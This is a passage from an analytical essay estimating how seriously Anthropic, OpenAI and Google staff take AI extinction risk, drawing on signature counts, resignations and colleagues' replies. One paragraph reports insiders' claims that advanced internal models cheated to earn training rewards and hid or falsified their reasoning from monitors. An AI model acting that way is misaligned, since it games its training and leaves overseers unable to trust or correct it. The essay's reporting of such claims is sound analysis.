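| Anthropic | 6 | 533 | 5,000 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 | Under 10,000 | Over 3% |
| Google | 5, all at DeepMind | 191 | Nearly 200,000, for all of Alphabet | 0.1% |

Anthropic's headcount is the least reliable because it comes from Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short item about the company's plan to sell shares. The other two headcounts are from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) and were already several months old in July. Google's share means very little, because Alphabet also employs people who sell advertising and run data centres, and DeepMind is only a small part of it.

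All three shares probably understate support among researchers. If 1,000 of Anthropic's 5,000 employees did research and all 533 signers were among them, more than half of the researchers would have signed. A signature is also a poor measure of worry. Some people may have signed because a manager did, and some who wanted a ban may have refused to sign anything so mild. Employees who weren't worried had no statement of their own to sign, so they can't be told apart from people who were on holiday, didn't care or never saw the list. Without assumptions about the staff who didn't sign, the share at Anthropic who agreed with the request could be from about 11% to 100%.

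About 1,050 employees of the three companies signed the July statement, 70 times as many as the 15 who had signed the call for a ban. No corporate leader at any of the three had signed the call for a ban. Nine months of rapid progress in AI may explain part of the difference, and so may the July organisers' recruiting inside the labs. Much of the rest is probably because the July statement asked for less and had the executives' approval. The July statement doesn't test Neel Nanda's guess that few lab employees would call for every lab to shut down, because a person can want to be able to slow or stop AI development without wanting it stopped now.

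Employees' willingness to sign a public statement may depend on their company's views as well as their own. At an early count, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed a February 2026 letter seeking limits on military uses of AI. OpenAI had endorsed the July statement, and its number of signers was about eight times as high as in February. Google had not endorsed it, and its number was only slightly higher, at 191. This is weak evidence, because the letters concerned different subjects and the February count was incomplete.

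### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Because he mainly built models rather than working on their safety, he counts as an AI researcher, not a safety researcher, although much of the public now associates him with AI safety.

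Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", but he did not accuse either of faking its safety work. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises Coxon's argument as a claim that this work can't withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

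He also wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. This claim about other people's beliefs matters more for estimating what the field thinks, but "could" covers a chance of 1% as well as one of 60%. The claim also seems to conflict with his statement that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Perhaps he meant that they accept the danger in theory but don't act on it. If he was right about OpenAI, though, its staff may well be less worried than Anthropic's, and an outsider shouldn't treat the two companies as one group.

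### The replies from his colleagues

After previous resignations, outsiders mostly had one person's account of a company. This time, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon, who had left. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

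Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as adding, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

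The three longer posts differed more than the coverage suggested. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, a little over four years away. Hubinger's was ten years, and Marks's was "the next few years". Only Hubinger gave a probability. Hubinger also defended Anthropic's efforts, while Coxon thought the company was behaving irresponsibly, so the two could disagree about whether to keep working there even if they agreed completely about the danger.

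If Marks is right about seniority, the public could overestimate how worried lab employees are even if journalists didn't favor alarming views. Reporters prefer to quote team leaders and executives, who by his account are the most worried employees. Suppose that junior staff at a lab put the risk at 10% on average, senior staff put it at 25%, and one employee in ten is senior. The lab's average is then 11.5%, but a newspaper that quotes only senior staff will report 25%. However, Marks was describing an impression and gave no figures. Junior employees may also be more careful about what they tell a team leader.

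Such a pattern could have several causes. Senior people may know more about unreleased models, which would make their worry better informed. They may have joined earlier, when most people who took a job at an AI safety company were already afraid of AI. Or they may have less to lose by admitting their worry. An anonymous survey that recorded how long people had worked at the company and what information they had access to would help separate these explanations.

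### Who disagreed?

A fair test needs to look for lab employees who thought Coxon was wrong. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, writes that hundreds of people in the industry responded and that some had doubts. But neither VandeHei and Allen nor Lichtenberg names anyone working at Anthropic who contradicted Coxon. The clearest objection from someone with frontier-lab experience came from Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She complained that talk of extinction was crowding out discussion of more immediate dangers, such as AI that already helps armies kill people. She disagreed about priorities and did not give a lower p(doom).

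The apparent lack of dissent could mean that hardly anyone at Anthropic disagreed, or that those who did had little to gain by arguing with a team leader in front of millions of people. An employee who wrote "I work here and I think the risk is tiny" would have started a public quarrel with colleagues just as the company was preparing for an IPO. Reporters may also have found agreement from current employees more newsworthy than doubt.

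We can estimate how much the three supportive replies should change a reader's mind by imagining two versions of Anthropic's safety staff. In the calm version, 20% are as worried as Coxon. In the worried version, 80% are. If Hubinger, Marks and Benton were a random sample, the chance that all three would be worried is 0.8% in the calm version and 51% in the worried one. Their replies would then be 64 times as likely in the worried version as in the calm one.

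But the three men chose to reply. If worried colleagues were ten times as likely as calm ones to do so, about 71% of the people replying would be worried even in the calm version, and 98% in the worried one. Three worried replies would then be only about two and a half times as likely in the worried version. That is weak evidence against a calm majority, and it is weaker still if people reply partly because they have seen a colleague do it.

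The number of people who read Coxon's post is no evidence of how many researchers agree with him. Lichtenberg notes that the post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's warning that the world was in peril when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen in September because it was already angry about data centres. He also describes how repetition can make a belief seem more plausible, whether it is true or false.

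### Comparing Hubinger's figure with others

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is far below those of the most pessimistic public voices, such as Roman Yampolskiy and Robert Miles, who both give 90% or more. It is close to the lower end of Amodei's and Geoffrey Hinton's ranges, which both start at 10%. But "more than 10%" is only a minimum, and someone who privately believes 40% could write the same words.

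The surveys help to place Hubinger's estimate, but their time limits differ from his. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment with no deadline, so Hubinger's minimum is more than twice as high for a narrower outcome in a much shorter time. The median safety leader at the 2026 summit gave 25% for the period up to 2100. If Hubinger thinks nearly all the danger will come in the next decade, his estimate for the century might be only a little over 10%. If he thinks the risk will continue at the same yearly rate, 10% per decade compounds to about 54% by 2100. The safety leaders' 25% lies between these two figures, so his estimate is compatible with a view much like that of the typical safety leader.

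Nolan instead compares Hubinger's figure with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which found a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when the question mentioned humans losing control of advanced AI. Nolan describes the second figure as close to Hubinger's, but it was a median with no ten-year limit, whereas Hubinger's was a minimum for the next decade. The survey's two medians are also hard to reconcile, because AI causing extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than AI causing extinction by any means. The higher number must come from the wording of the question or from differences between the people who answered each version.

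Hubinger's post makes it harder to believe that the typical safety researcher at a frontier lab privately agrees with the typical AI researcher in the surveys. I draw that conclusion cautiously, because Hubinger leads an alignment team and Anthropic attracts people who worry about alignment. The post doesn't put the lab's safety staff in the same group as Yampolskiy, though a reader of the headlines might think it does.

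### Robinson's departure and the November report

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he had led transparency work on the company's safety team. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 product launches, so he had seen far more of its safety work than most employees.

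He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method that gets more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as about culture rather than a missing rule. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

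Robinson wants labs to operate as carefully as nuclear power stations, which people do build and run for decades. Someone with his view might put the risk of extinction at 3% and think that far too high for such a sloppy process, or might put it at 50%. The press fairly counted him among a growing number of worried insiders, but a reader who assumes he shares Coxon's views is guessing. His case also shows that resignations needn't select for the most extreme people, since a careful critic with a moderate proposal can leave a company and still get into *The Atlantic*.

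In November, Mills (2026) gave a broader account in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or showed a misleading version to the people monitoring them.

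Some insiders believed researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Even the optimists accepted that there was a serious problem, which counts against the idea of a calm majority. But the debate was about whether to release or train particular models, and someone who refuses to release a model because criminals could use it to hack banks may still have a low p(doom).

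Anonymity protected these people from their employers better than posting under their own names would have, so restrictions on speech should have affected what they said less. The other filters still applied, because a person who thinks everything is under control has little reason to contact a reporter, and a reporter has little reason to write about that view. If 25 sources all worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would be about one in 600 of the companies' combined staff, and some worked elsewhere. Mills's "many employees" could mean fifty people or several thousand.

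Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which seems to conflict with what Marks wrote in September, that concern rises with seniority. Both could be right if Marks meant senior researchers and the employees meant the people who run the business. Executives may also be as afraid as anyone else but make decisions that look complacent to the people below them, because they expect a competitor to go ahead anyway. Employees can see those decisions more easily than the fears behind them, and outsiders have the same difficulty when they try to infer a manager's p(doom) from a product launch.

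### Do company warnings serve the companies?

Critics of the labs have another explanation for the alarm, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares, aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), reports that experts, analysts and former government evaluators saw the companies' warnings as a bid for public favour and a way to set the terms of their own oversight. Shoker added that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven future threats than surveillance, war or the environmental effects of data centres.

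Sceptics of regulation make a similar accusation for opposite political reasons. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Investors in AI also have money at stake.

The objection works best against statements that companies approved. The signers of the July statement asked for a system that would bind every lab at once, which suits a company that fears losing ground if it slows down alone. The same fear could lead a sincere researcher to sign. We can't tell the two motives apart from the text, so the 1,134 signatures are weaker evidence of private alarm than they look.

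Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers openly criticised the group. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. This looks more like staff constraining their executives than executives using staff for marketing. But Curi's sources also say that companies now see some regulation as inevitable and are trying to shape it in their favour.

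Hubinger's post contains two claims that would affect an investor differently. The claim that AI could kill everyone implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, which might help sell shares. The claim that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and isn't clearly on track to get one, is an admission about the company's own work that no sensible marketing department would choose to make. The objection about motives is therefore some reason to discount the first claim but almost no reason to discount the second.

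Coxon's financial loss was clearer. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still had a financial interest in AI because he owned equity in OpenAI, but he had just told millions of people that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, which was unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

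A personal sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity because an insincere person probably wouldn't make it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the person gives up or risks. A 27-year-old with experience at two frontier labs could easily find another well-paid job, and someone who expects disaster within a few years may not value shares very highly. Employees who spoke out while still at Anthropic took a smaller risk than they would have at a company whose leaders avoid the subject, because Amodei himself warns of catastrophe. Even a resignation that involves a great sacrifice is evidence only of what one person believes. Coxon could be sincere but wrong about the danger or about how many of his colleagues share his fear.

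Azeem Azhar, who invests in AI and writes about it, proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity. If the company really believes that its technology could cause extinction, he wrote, it should disclose the risk in the document that it files before selling shares. Failing this test would be more informative than passing it, because lawyers like to list every conceivable danger in such documents so that investors can't sue over an omitted risk. Delaying a profitable model would be stronger evidence of sincerity because it would cost the company more money, and here the record of Anthropic and OpenAI is mixed. Both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, but OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.
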